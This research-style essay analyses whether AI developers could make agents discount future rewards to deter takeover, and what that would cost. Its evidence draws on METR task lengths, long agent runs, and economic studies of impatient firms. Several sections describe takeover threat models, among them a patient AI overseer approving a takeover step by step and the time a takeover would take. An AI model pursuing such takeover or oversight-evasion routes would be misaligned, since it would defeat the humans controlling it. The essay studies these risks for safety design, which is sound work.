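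They also cite data on Swedish men showing that chief executives of large companies scored lower than doctors on cognitive tests (0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2) but earned about three times as much. They take this as a sign that raw information-processing ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies may choose executives for their connections or persuasiveness, and an AI might have other advantages that these tests don't measure.

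If the distant future is as hard to predict as they claim, an overseer's estimates of it will be poor, but a patient rival's will be nearly as poor, so the firm loses little. This argument is strongest for business strategy in a fast-changing market and weaker for a bridge or a power station, which may pay off late but fairly predictably. Patience is also useful when prediction fails, since a patient agent can build up cash, skills and spare capacity for whatever happens. A human executive can do that too, but only by overruling or rewarding an agent that has no reason of its own to do so.

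Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true. By 2026, researchers were routinely using it to train language-model agents, including on AppWorld tasks of up to 50 turns, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes research agents that carry out experiments over several days. But Barak and Edelman also argued that learning gets harder as rewards move further away, because any step may lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps and fewer than 1% get through 500. The doubts raised in the survey about very long tasks suggest that this problem remains.

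AI systems also proved several long-open theorems in 2026. By Barak and Edelman's definition, a proof is short-term work because others can judge the finished product on its own merits, so these results don't show that AI has an advantage in long-term work. Their definition depends on how soon someone can evaluate the work, while a discount depends on how long the agent waits for its reward. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days would give the reward for a four-day proof search about a fifth of its full weight. A year-long search would be worth practically nothing to it unless an overseer could tell along the way which unfinished ideas were promising.

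A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that science often depends on long programmes whose value is unclear for years. The reader cited Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. The outline wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An overseer who rewarded only visible progress might have abandoned that work, while a patient agent with good judgement might have continued. Nobody has yet tested Barak and Edelman's claim about company strategy by comparing AI agents' decisions with an executive's over a decade, because capable agents are still too new.

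Joe Carlsmith considers a similar arrangement in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, then keep asking it what to do next as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward you give for its latest suggestion. If you can recognise good suggestions, the best way for it to earn that reward is to suggest steps that put you on course for the billion dollars, even though it doesn't care what happens next year.

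Carlsmith thinks this could work in some cases and would be considerably safer than using an AI that pursues the billion dollars for its own sake. But *Scheming AIs* lists several reasons for doubt. People may be unable to judge the steps of the hardest tasks, or to build an AI that cares only about the short term. Someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term planner. And the method may be less competitive than training an AI directly on long-term results.

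Carlsmith also points out that there isn't enough time to train an AI directly on long projects. Teaching it to maximise profit over a year, for example, would take many attempts that each last a year. A developer that wants a patient agent may therefore also have to reward short pieces of work by their estimated long-run effect. For projects that take years, this would shrink the rival's advantage, since both firms would depend on an overseer's estimates. For tasks that take hours or days, the rival can still train on real results, and an agent that learns from them may find good strategies that no overseer would have approved.

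### When the overseer is a patient AI

People could not rate every step taken by thousands of fast agents, so a firm would be tempted to give the job to another AI. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safest for the overseer to judge whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the project personally. That is very restrictive, and they expect it will often be better to judge how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. They think it is less safe to let a more powerful predictor make the judgement. For example, if traders in a prediction market rated the loan summaries, they might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

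An AI overseer with its own long-term goals would be even more dangerous. The proof that a one-step agent can act like a patient one holds for any value function V, including one that assigns a high value to a takeover. If a patient AI supplied the ratings, the short-sighted agent could carry out the takeover one approved step at a time. The agent's half-life would not prevent this, because it would be rewarded at every step. If the overseer were impatient too, the same problem would arise one level up, because someone would have to reward it today for an accurate forecast of year 10.

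Some protection would remain, because the overseer would control only the ratings. People could still inspect the steps it approved, compare its ratings with those of other models, and veto anything they didn't understand. But vetoing everything people don't understand would also block good ideas that look strange at first, as Move 37 did, so a firm under competitive pressure would have a reason to use the veto less and less.

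Human overseers don't entirely remove the danger either. Carlsmith warns that rewarding short-term work for its long-run effects may teach an AI to care about those effects. The overseer's judgement is also too imprecise to control which long-term goal the AI learns. For example, an overseer may be able to tell that a decision will probably help the company over three years, but not whether it will seriously harm others. The AI could then learn to pursue the company's success regardless of the harm.

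A developer that used a patient AI as the overseer could still truthfully advertise that its working agents have a half-life of 1.8 days. A customer or regulator would also have to examine the overseer that rates the agents' work to find out how patient the whole system was.

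## How long the work lasts that AI agents are given

How much a firm would lose today by deliberately making its agents discount the future depends on the jobs they do and how long they wait to be rewarded. The working hours a job takes a person can differ from the clock time it takes an agent, and the principal may not benefit until years after the work is finished. A discount based on calendar time reduces a reward's value according to how long the agent waits for it. If an agent does a week of human work in an afternoon and is rewarded as soon as it finishes, a discount with a half-life of one day would therefore reduce the reward's value only a little.

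### METR's task lengths

The best-known figures for the length of AI tasks are based on how long the tasks would take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each would take a skilled person who is new to the project, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

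In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The main result, relayed from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

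The figure is rough because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that METR's earlier tests covered jobs of a day or two, while engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

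Even taken at face value, a working week of human labor takes an agent little time. An agent five times as fast as a person would do 40 hours of work in 8. If it discounts rewards with a half-life of a day, the final reward has 79% of its full weight when the job starts. At the current pace, job length would double twice more in about seven months, to four working weeks. The same agent would need 32 hours for a job of that length, and the final reward would start at 40% of its full weight. If agents became faster, it would take longer for the starting weight to fall that low.

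### Everyday tasks at AI companies

The tasks that agents complete reliably in practice are much shorter. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

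Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used a stricter standard of 80% success. By that standard, agents could handle real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast.

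An agent that works five times as fast as a person needs about 1.6 hours for a task that takes a person eight. A half-life of a day would reduce the reward for that task by only about 5%. Deterring an uncapped takeover that takes 30 days would require a half-life of seven hours, which would reduce the reward by 15%, and deterring one that takes a week would require a half-life of 1.7 hours, which would reduce it by nearly half. So if takeovers could be that fast, a discount steep enough to deter them would begin to affect even routine work.

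Firms also expand their use of agents by running more of them at once. Infobae reported that in October the average OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and that two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times. Running agents in parallel increases total agent time without making any one agent wait longer, so discounting by calendar time doesn't penalise it.

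### Three long runs of 2026

Some projects take much longer. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes an 11-day run in which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

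Suppose that the agents had received their whole reward at the end. At the start, they would have given it this much of its full weight:

| Run | Length | Half-life of a day | Half-life of a month | Half-life of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 7.9% | 92% | 99% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 0.05% | 78% | 98% |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 0.000006% | 57% | 96% |

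If an agent spread its effort evenly over the run and discounted the future with a half-life of a day, the final reward would have to be worth 4.6 times the total effort to justify the 88-hour run, about 270 times for the 11-day run and about a million times for the 24-day run. With a half-life of a month, a reward worth less than 1.4 times the effort would be enough for any of them.

A half-life of a month would therefore do almost no commercial harm, but it would add little safety. A takeover that takes half a year spans only six half-lives, so the discount deters it only if the gain is less than about 67 times what the agent gives up. The nine-day half-life that deters a takeover with a millionfold gain is a better compromise. With that half-life, the 24-day job would have to return 2.9 times its cost for the agent to take it on, which a valuable research project might well do.

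Even an agent with a half-life of a day might accept part of the work. If the 24-day job returned ten times its total cost, the agent would refuse to start it but would take over for the last seven days. A firm could use patient agents or people for the early stages and impatient agents to finish, but the patient agents would then choose the direction of the work.

Dividing the work among many agents also shortens the wait. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours could supply up to 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. This helps only when the work can be split into parts. If each experiment in a series depends on the last, 10,000 agents take just as long as ten.

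The harm from discounting depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Anthropic's and Axiom's agents were translating known proofs, and a computer can check each small part as soon as an agent writes it. Their developers could reward each part immediately, as in milestone payment, so a discount with a half-life of a day might do little harm even over 24 days. A search for a new proof is harder to reward in pieces, so a discount might hurt the 88-hour run more than the 24-day one.

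### Discounting the same work by turns

A discount per turn would affect these projects very differently. If an agent takes one turn a minute throughout, the three runs last 5,280, 15,840 and 34,560 turns. At γ = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 turns, or just over an hour, so even the shortest run spans 77 half-lives. For the final reward to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.99987 for the shortest run and 0.99998 for the longest.

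In a large team, though, each agent might take only a few hundred turns on its own part. The tests in *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are about that long. Agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as how an imaginary organism with three sets of genes passes on its traits. They made more than 60 tool calls on average in the standard version and more than 400 in the longest one. If each call counts as a turn, a reward at the end keeps 55% of its weight after 60 turns at γ = 0.99 and 1.8% after 400. At γ = 0.95, it keeps 4.6% after 60 turns and practically nothing after 400.

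Monitoring is a practical case where an agent could avoid most of a per-turn discount by waiting. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, compared with 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that checks a 30-day training run every hour takes 720 turns, and γ = 0.99 per turn would cut its final reward to less than 0.1% of its full value. If it could ask the computer to wake it at the end, it would take one turn and lose only 1%. If the discount instead halved the reward's weight for each day of delay, the final reward would have about a billionth of its full weight at the start of the run, however often the agent checked.

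### Work that is slow at any speed

Faster agents can't shorten every delay before a payoff. A drug company has to wait to see how its patients do, and a builder has to wait for permits and for concrete to set. Construction of the third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia began in 2013, and the reactor entered commercial operation in 2023. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. An agent with a half-life of a year would give a payoff three years away 12.5% of its full weight and one ten years away about 0.1%.

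Suppose a power plant needs two years of design and eight years of licensing and construction. An agent that does the design ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2. If the agent's half-life is a year, the weight it gives the payoff rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is still too low for almost any ordinary investment to be worthwhile. Agents with a half-life of a month or less wouldn't plan such a project for the plant's own payoff.

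Impatient agents could still help operate a data centre. In 2018, Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, and the energy savings followed quickly, so even an agent with a discounting half-life of one day could do this work nearly as well as a patient one. Such an agent would be less suited to deciding where to build the next data centre, because the results of that decision take years to appear.

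Running a business falls in between, because most of its payoffs arrive within weeks but some take years. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine with $500 of starting money and a daily fee of $2. The agents found suppliers, ordered stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a single human player. But every model failed badly in some runs, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

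An impatient agent could fail at this job without making any mistake. Suppose $100 of stock arrives three days after it is ordered and sells evenly over the next ten days for $200. With a half-life of 1.8 days, the agent values those sales at only $16 at the time of ordering, so it lets the machine run empty. The order is worthwhile only if the half-life is nearly eight days or longer. Restocking is about the most routine investment a shop makes, so failing to do it is a serious handicap.

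A developer could easily miss the problem in testing. If each simulated day takes ten minutes and the agent discounts by the real clock, a half-life of 1.8 days spans about 259 simulated days. The agent would restock normally in the simulator but stop restocking in a real shop. To avoid this, the developer would have to tie the discount to the simulated date during tests.

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods for less than they cost, which makes no sense at any discount rate. A model's patience would matter much for profits only once the model was capable enough to avoid that mistake.

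### Carlsmith on the demand for long-term agents

Before anyone could buy such agents, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered short-term objectives as a safety measure and thought they might well help. But Carlsmith worried that training on tasks with many steps might produce agents with longer-term objectives by default. Carlsmith also worried that people and institutions would probably want agents with long-term objectives, since they have such objectives themselves and would want machines to run factories and companies, manage experiments and pursue political outcomes.

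Carlsmith also gave the main argument against this, which is that a firm could replace a chief executive with a combination of systems, none of which has a long-term goal of its own. One might predict how a plan would affect earnings, another might propose plans that score well, and a third might predict whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical. A fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. People could do some of these jobs, but Carlsmith expected that they would delay the process more as the machines got faster, and that firms would come under pressure to automate all of it.

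OpenAI's announcements partly fit this prediction. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It plans a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. The company is offering longer and more independent work, but its staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This arrangement is closer to Carlsmith's combination of parts than to an agent with its own ten-year aim.

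Demand is strong even for that more limited arrangement. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. In a survey, researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months. These researchers work for an AI company and don't pay the bill, so the figures may not apply to ordinary customers. But they do suggest that agents can be very valuable without any long-term objective.

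People may be keeping the slow decisions for themselves partly because agents are still poor at them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee. One reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reinforcement learning works less well where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

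For now, a firm would often lose little by making its agents impatient, because it wouldn't trust even a patient agent with decisions whose results take a long time to appear. That could change quickly if the agents' judgement improves. No developer has sold an impatient agent beside a patient one, so nobody knows how much less customers would pay for it.

Success on long tasks doesn't show how patient today's agents are. An agent may finish a 24-day project because it values the result, or because it does whatever comes next on a list. Failure is just as hard to interpret. When Luo and colleagues let models choose how long to experiment, Qwen3-235b cut its tool calls on one task from about 99 to 25, and its score fell by more than 6 points. DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls on the genetics task from about 71 to 12 and scored slightly better. Luo and colleagues suspect that agents stop early because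 they are overconfident or give up, but an impatient agent would stop early too. A researcher could test for impatience by changing only the date on which the result is rewarded. An impatient agent would do less work as the reward moved further away, while an overconfident one would stop at the same point each time.

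## Evidence from impatient firms and governments

Many firms have competed under managers who cared too much about the next quarter, and they are probably the closest thing to a field test of how impatience harms a competitor. The comparison is loose because economists can't observe a manager's discount rate directly. They have to infer it from the projects a firm takes on, and a firm may turn down a slow project for reasons other than impatience.

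### Cancer drugs that take a long time to test

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied cancer drug development, where the payoff delay is unusually easy to measure. To win approval for a cancer drug in the US, a company usually has to show that patients live longer with it. This is quick to show for advanced cancers, because most patients soon die without an effective treatment, but can take more than a decade for early-stage ones. A private company funded a 3-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

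Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials in a US registry from 1973 to 2011 and compared the counts with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, sorted by type and stage of cancer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10% of patients live five years, and about 6,000 for cancers still confined to one place, where about 70% of patients live that long. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

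Early cancers might have fewer trials for reasons other than delay, such as being harder to treat or having patients who are less desperate for new drugs. Budish and colleagues checked this by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators often approve drugs for these blood cancers based on blood cell counts and similar measures, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, those with higher survival did not have fewer trials. Using this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimated that each extra year of delay changes research investment by 7% to 23%.

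But a patient government would also prefer a quick project to a slow one, other things being equal. The evidence for excessive impatience therefore comes from comparing public and private funders. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. But about half of all trials in the registry have no sponsor listed. Public funders may also have deliberately chosen work that companies neglected, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much more patient public funders are.

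Patents complicate the result further. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. Suppose society discounts a drug's benefits by a factor δ per year, which includes the risk that something better replaces it. An impatient firm uses a lower factor, ηδ. If the trial takes t years and the patent lasts T years, the firm compares the cost with profits weighted by

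(ηδ)^t + (ηδ)^(t+1) + … + (ηδ)^(T−1),

while the weights on the benefits to society are δ^t + δ^(t+1) + … without end. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the share of the drug's discounted useful life that counts for the firm. With δ = 0.95, and η = 0.95 for an impatient firm, the shares are:

| | 3-year trial | 15-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, 20-year patent | 58% | 23% |
| Impatient firm, permanent patent | 44% | 24% |
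| Impatient firm, 20-year patent | 36% | 10% |

Either impatience or the fixed patent term alone would discourage long trials. Budish and colleagues can't say how much of the missing research is due to impatience, and the patent term might explain most of it.

They also estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer delays. At $100,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. This figure overstates the harm from impatience because it measures the benefit of getting drugs to market sooner, which would be valuable even if every firm were perfectly patient.

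The blood cancers are an encouraging example for getting slow work out of an impatient agent. A trusted early measure gave companies a reason to do research whose full benefit would take years to appear, much as approval feedback is meant to do for an agent. Survival also improved more for these cancers than for others with similar starting rates, so the research did more than improve blood counts. But doctors already had good reason to think that those counts predicted survival, and many early cancers have no such measure. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer depended on either an early measure or publicly funded trials.

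### Listed and private firms

Researchers can also look for impatience by comparing firms with different kinds of owners. Shareholders in a listed company can sell as soon as profits disappoint, which may push its managers toward quick results. Most of the larger private firms in the US have fewer than ten shareholders, and the main owner usually runs the business.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matched listed US firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested an average of 6.8% of their assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed firms. Their investment also responded 4.4 times as strongly when growing sales suggested that investing would be profitable. Firms that joined the stock market without raising new money invested less afterwards, and their investment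 became less responsive to these opportunities.

Managers who wanted a quiet life would also invest too little. To separate this from impatience, Asker and colleagues measured how much share prices react to news about profits. Listed firms were as responsive to investment opportunities as private firms where prices didn't react, but much less responsive where prices reacted strongly. Private firms behaved the same in both cases. This is fairly good evidence that pressure for short-term profit was at least part of the cause.

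The result has limits. The typical listed firm and the typical private firm both invested little in most years, so the gap in averages comes from firms making larger investments. Most of the matched listed firms were small, and the largest tenth of all listed firms responded to opportunities more strongly than the private firms. The data also left out spending on research and development (R&D), where impatience should matter most.

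US tax returns, which include R&D, suggest that listed firms make more long-term investments than private ones. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found that the two groups invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed firms spent about 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. Shareholder pressure over earnings reduced this lead but did not eliminate it. An earlier summary of the research, *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (Kawano, Patel and Rao, 2018), reported that R&D's share of a firm's investment rose by 17 percentage points after the firm joined the stock market. It acknowledges that some firms may have listed because they already planned to do more research and needed the money.

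A stock market listing seems to bring both more impatience and cheaper capital, and the capital may matter more for research. An AI developer with impatient agents might similarly keep up with its rivals if it had more money or computing power. These extra resources would hide the loss from discounting the future, but the developer would still do better with the same resources and patient agents.

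### Making managers short-sighted on purpose

Managers also face pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Accounting rules make US firms subtract R&D from profits immediately, so a manager who is about to miss a forecast can cut research to meet it. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, almost half of the US executives said they would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss their target.

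Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, used data on about 1,500 listed US companies from 1990 to 2018 to compare firms that had just met their forecasts with firms that had just missed them. At the firms that just met their forecasts, R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower, growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower, and top executives earned 3.6% more. Terry doesn't interpret these gaps as the effect of meeting a target, since the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a firm with a strong underlying business can more easily cut research when it needs to.

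To estimate the overall effect, Terry built a model of the economy in which managers want more research than is good for their firm, perhaps for prestige or to run something bigger. Boards respond by penalising managers who miss profit targets. When the model is fitted to the data, these penalties raise the average firm's value by about 1%. But they also reduce research that other firms would have learned from, so the economy grows 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly and people are about 1% worse off. Terry's 2017 draft put the loss of growth at 0.1 points a year, so the figure depends heavily on how the model is set up.

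This may be the closest human parallel to a deliberate discount. The board makes its manager more short-sighted because it doesn't fully trust what the manager wants, and the firm benefits. But the pressure is very light, equivalent on average to a 2.4% increase in the cost of research. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days would treat a project that pays off in one week as if it cost nearly 15 times as much.

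Terry's model also helps explain why the damage from short-termism is hard to find. Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, notes that critics have accused American companies of short-sightedness for at least 35 years. If they were right, the consequences should have appeared by now. Kaplan finds no sign that corporate profitability has eroded, and little of what the critics predicted in company valuations or the record of venture capital and private equity funds. Those funds are a useful check because they could have made unusually high returns by financing good projects that listed firms had passed over.

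This is strong evidence that impatience has not been ruining large companies, but weaker evidence against a loss like the one Terry estimates, which falls mostly on other firms and on consumers. Over 35 years, losing 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would leave output less than 2% lower, which is too little to see in a chart of profits. Profits can also stay high because competition is weak. And if all the large firms in an industry are about equally impatient, none of them loses business to a patient rival.

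### Patient people and patient countries

Research on households bears more directly on Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient end up with all the wealth. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real money, then linked the results to official records of their wealth. More patient people tended to rank higher in wealth. The association was large, stable over time, and present throughout the wealth distribution, not just among the very rich.

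People might be patient because they are already comfortable or had a good education. Epper and colleagues therefore accounted for factors including education, school grades, income, initial wealth, parents' wealth and limits on borrowing. The association remained large, and their results suggest that patient people are richer partly because they save more. The study did not experimentally change anyone's patience, so some other cause could still explain the association. The pattern is also much milder than Ramsey's extreme outcome, since less patient Danes rank lower in wealth on average but have not lost everything to more patient ones.

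Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues (2022), in *Patience and Comparative Development*, found a similar pattern across 76 countries. Countries with more patient people tend to have higher income per person, higher productivity, and more physical and human capital. The relationship also holds across regions of the same country and across individuals, but it is stronger across countries than across individuals.

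Cause and effect are even harder to separate here. Someone who expects high inflation or a civil war has a good reason to take money now, so a stable and prosperous country may make its people patient. *World Savings Day on October 30*, a statement from ECONtribute, the research cluster behind the study, says that political stability, education and free competition can contribute to patience. If these factors also make a country rich, they could produce much of the correlation even if patience had no effect. The figures may therefore overstate how much a developer would lose by lowering only an agent's discount factor.

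### Public projects and official discount rates

Governments, unlike firms, publish the discount rates they use. The British Treasury set a standard rate of 3.5% a year in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public projects, and kept it in the 2022 edition, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. Only half a percentage point of this is for pure impatience. Another point allows for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the benefits, and the remaining two are included because people in the future are expected to be richer and so need an extra pound less.

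In 1992, US guidance on public investment set a discount rate of 7%, an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. In 2003, the government issued guidance telling agencies to report results for federal regulations at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these rates with 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance.

These differences look small but have a large effect on slow projects. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 30 years is worth $1 billion/(1+r)^30 today, where r is the annual rate:

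| Annual rate | Half-life | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | $356 million |
| 7% | 10 years | $131 million |
| 20% | 3.8 years | $4 million |

A project that costs $200 million now and brings that benefit would pass at 3.5% and fail at 7%. At 20%, a rate that only a very impatient investor would use, it would have to cost less than about $4 million to pass. The rate also matters when benefits arrive gradually. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 billion and prevents $60 million of damage a year for 60 years. The benefits are worth about $1.5 billion at 3.5%, but only $840 million at 7% and $300 million at 20%.

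The estimate of lives lost to slow cancer research is just as sensitive to the discount rate. Budish and colleagues valued the losses of all future patients at $2.2 trillion, using a 5% rate and assuming that the number of patients grows by 1% a year. They note that other economists favour 2% or lower. At 2%, the same calculation gives $8.9 trillion.

As the official discount rate rises, long-lived infrastructure quickly starts to fail cost-benefit tests, even within the range that reasonable officials might choose. The rate doesn't determine what a government builds, because ministers can approve a project that fails the test or cancel one that passes. It is also a weak guide to how a country will fare. The US, for example, has often used a higher rate than Britain and is considerably richer.

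### From years to days

Impatient organisations can evidently last a long time. According to Asker and colleagues, listed US firms have responded weakly to investment opportunities since the 1980s, yet in tax data they still account for 60% of corporate R&D. The number of listed US firms has more than halved since 1997, perhaps because competition drove out impatient ones, but firms also leave the stock market when another company buys them or because they dislike its disclosure rules.

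In theory, selection is slow when the handicap is small, since a firm whose return is one percentage point lower takes decades to lose half its relative wealth. Over that time, a good product or a lucky invention can easily matter more than the handicap.

The discounts proposed for AI safety would be a far larger handicap. Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of large US companies in the 1990s and found that the companies required an average return of about 12% a year after inflation, which the two economists considered too high. That corresponds to a half-life of about six years. The 1.8-day half-life that would deter an uncapped takeover is about 1,200 times shorter, and the nine-day half-life for a takeover with a millionfold gain is more than 240 times shorter.

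A firm that requires a 7% annual return will accept a ten-year project if it pays back about twice its cost, while a firm that requires 12% needs a little over three times. The less patient firm rejects the projects in between but still accepts the best ones. An agent with a half-life of 1.8 days would require a multiple with more than 600 digits, so it would reject every such project. The survival of firms at 12% for decades is therefore no reason to expect a firm to survive with such an agent in charge of investment. Giving an agent the firms' 12% rate, a half-life of about six years, wouldn't provide much safety either, because a takeover that takes six months would lose only about 6% of its value to the agent.

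Competition between AI developers could also work faster than competition between the firms in these studies. A drug company has years of patent protection, and a manufacturer's customers may need months to change suppliers. A business that uses an AI agent through a standard software interface can sometimes switch to another developer's agent in an afternoon. A developer with even a modest handicap could therefore lose its customers long before the handicap appeared in the kind of data economists have for ordinary firms.

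## Whether developers would keep the discount in place

A developer whose customers can switch to a rival's agent in an afternoon has a strong reason to make its agent more patient. In 2019, a commenter on the half-life proposal predicted that a limit like this wouldn't last. Whether the commenter was right depends partly on how many rivals a developer has, how much they dislike losing to each other, and whether anyone would notice the change.

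### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

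Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from a lower safety level.

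If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead Δ limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Losing is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, so it prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e. A leader with a small lead over a bitter rival therefore has to take large risks. In the remaining case, where each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk.

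With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely throughout this table. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high enough, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

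All the teams would be better off if they could agree to be careful. When five teams are bitter rivals and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each has an expected payoff of 0.08. If all five chose full safety, each could expect 0.2, but a team that chose it alone would probably lose.

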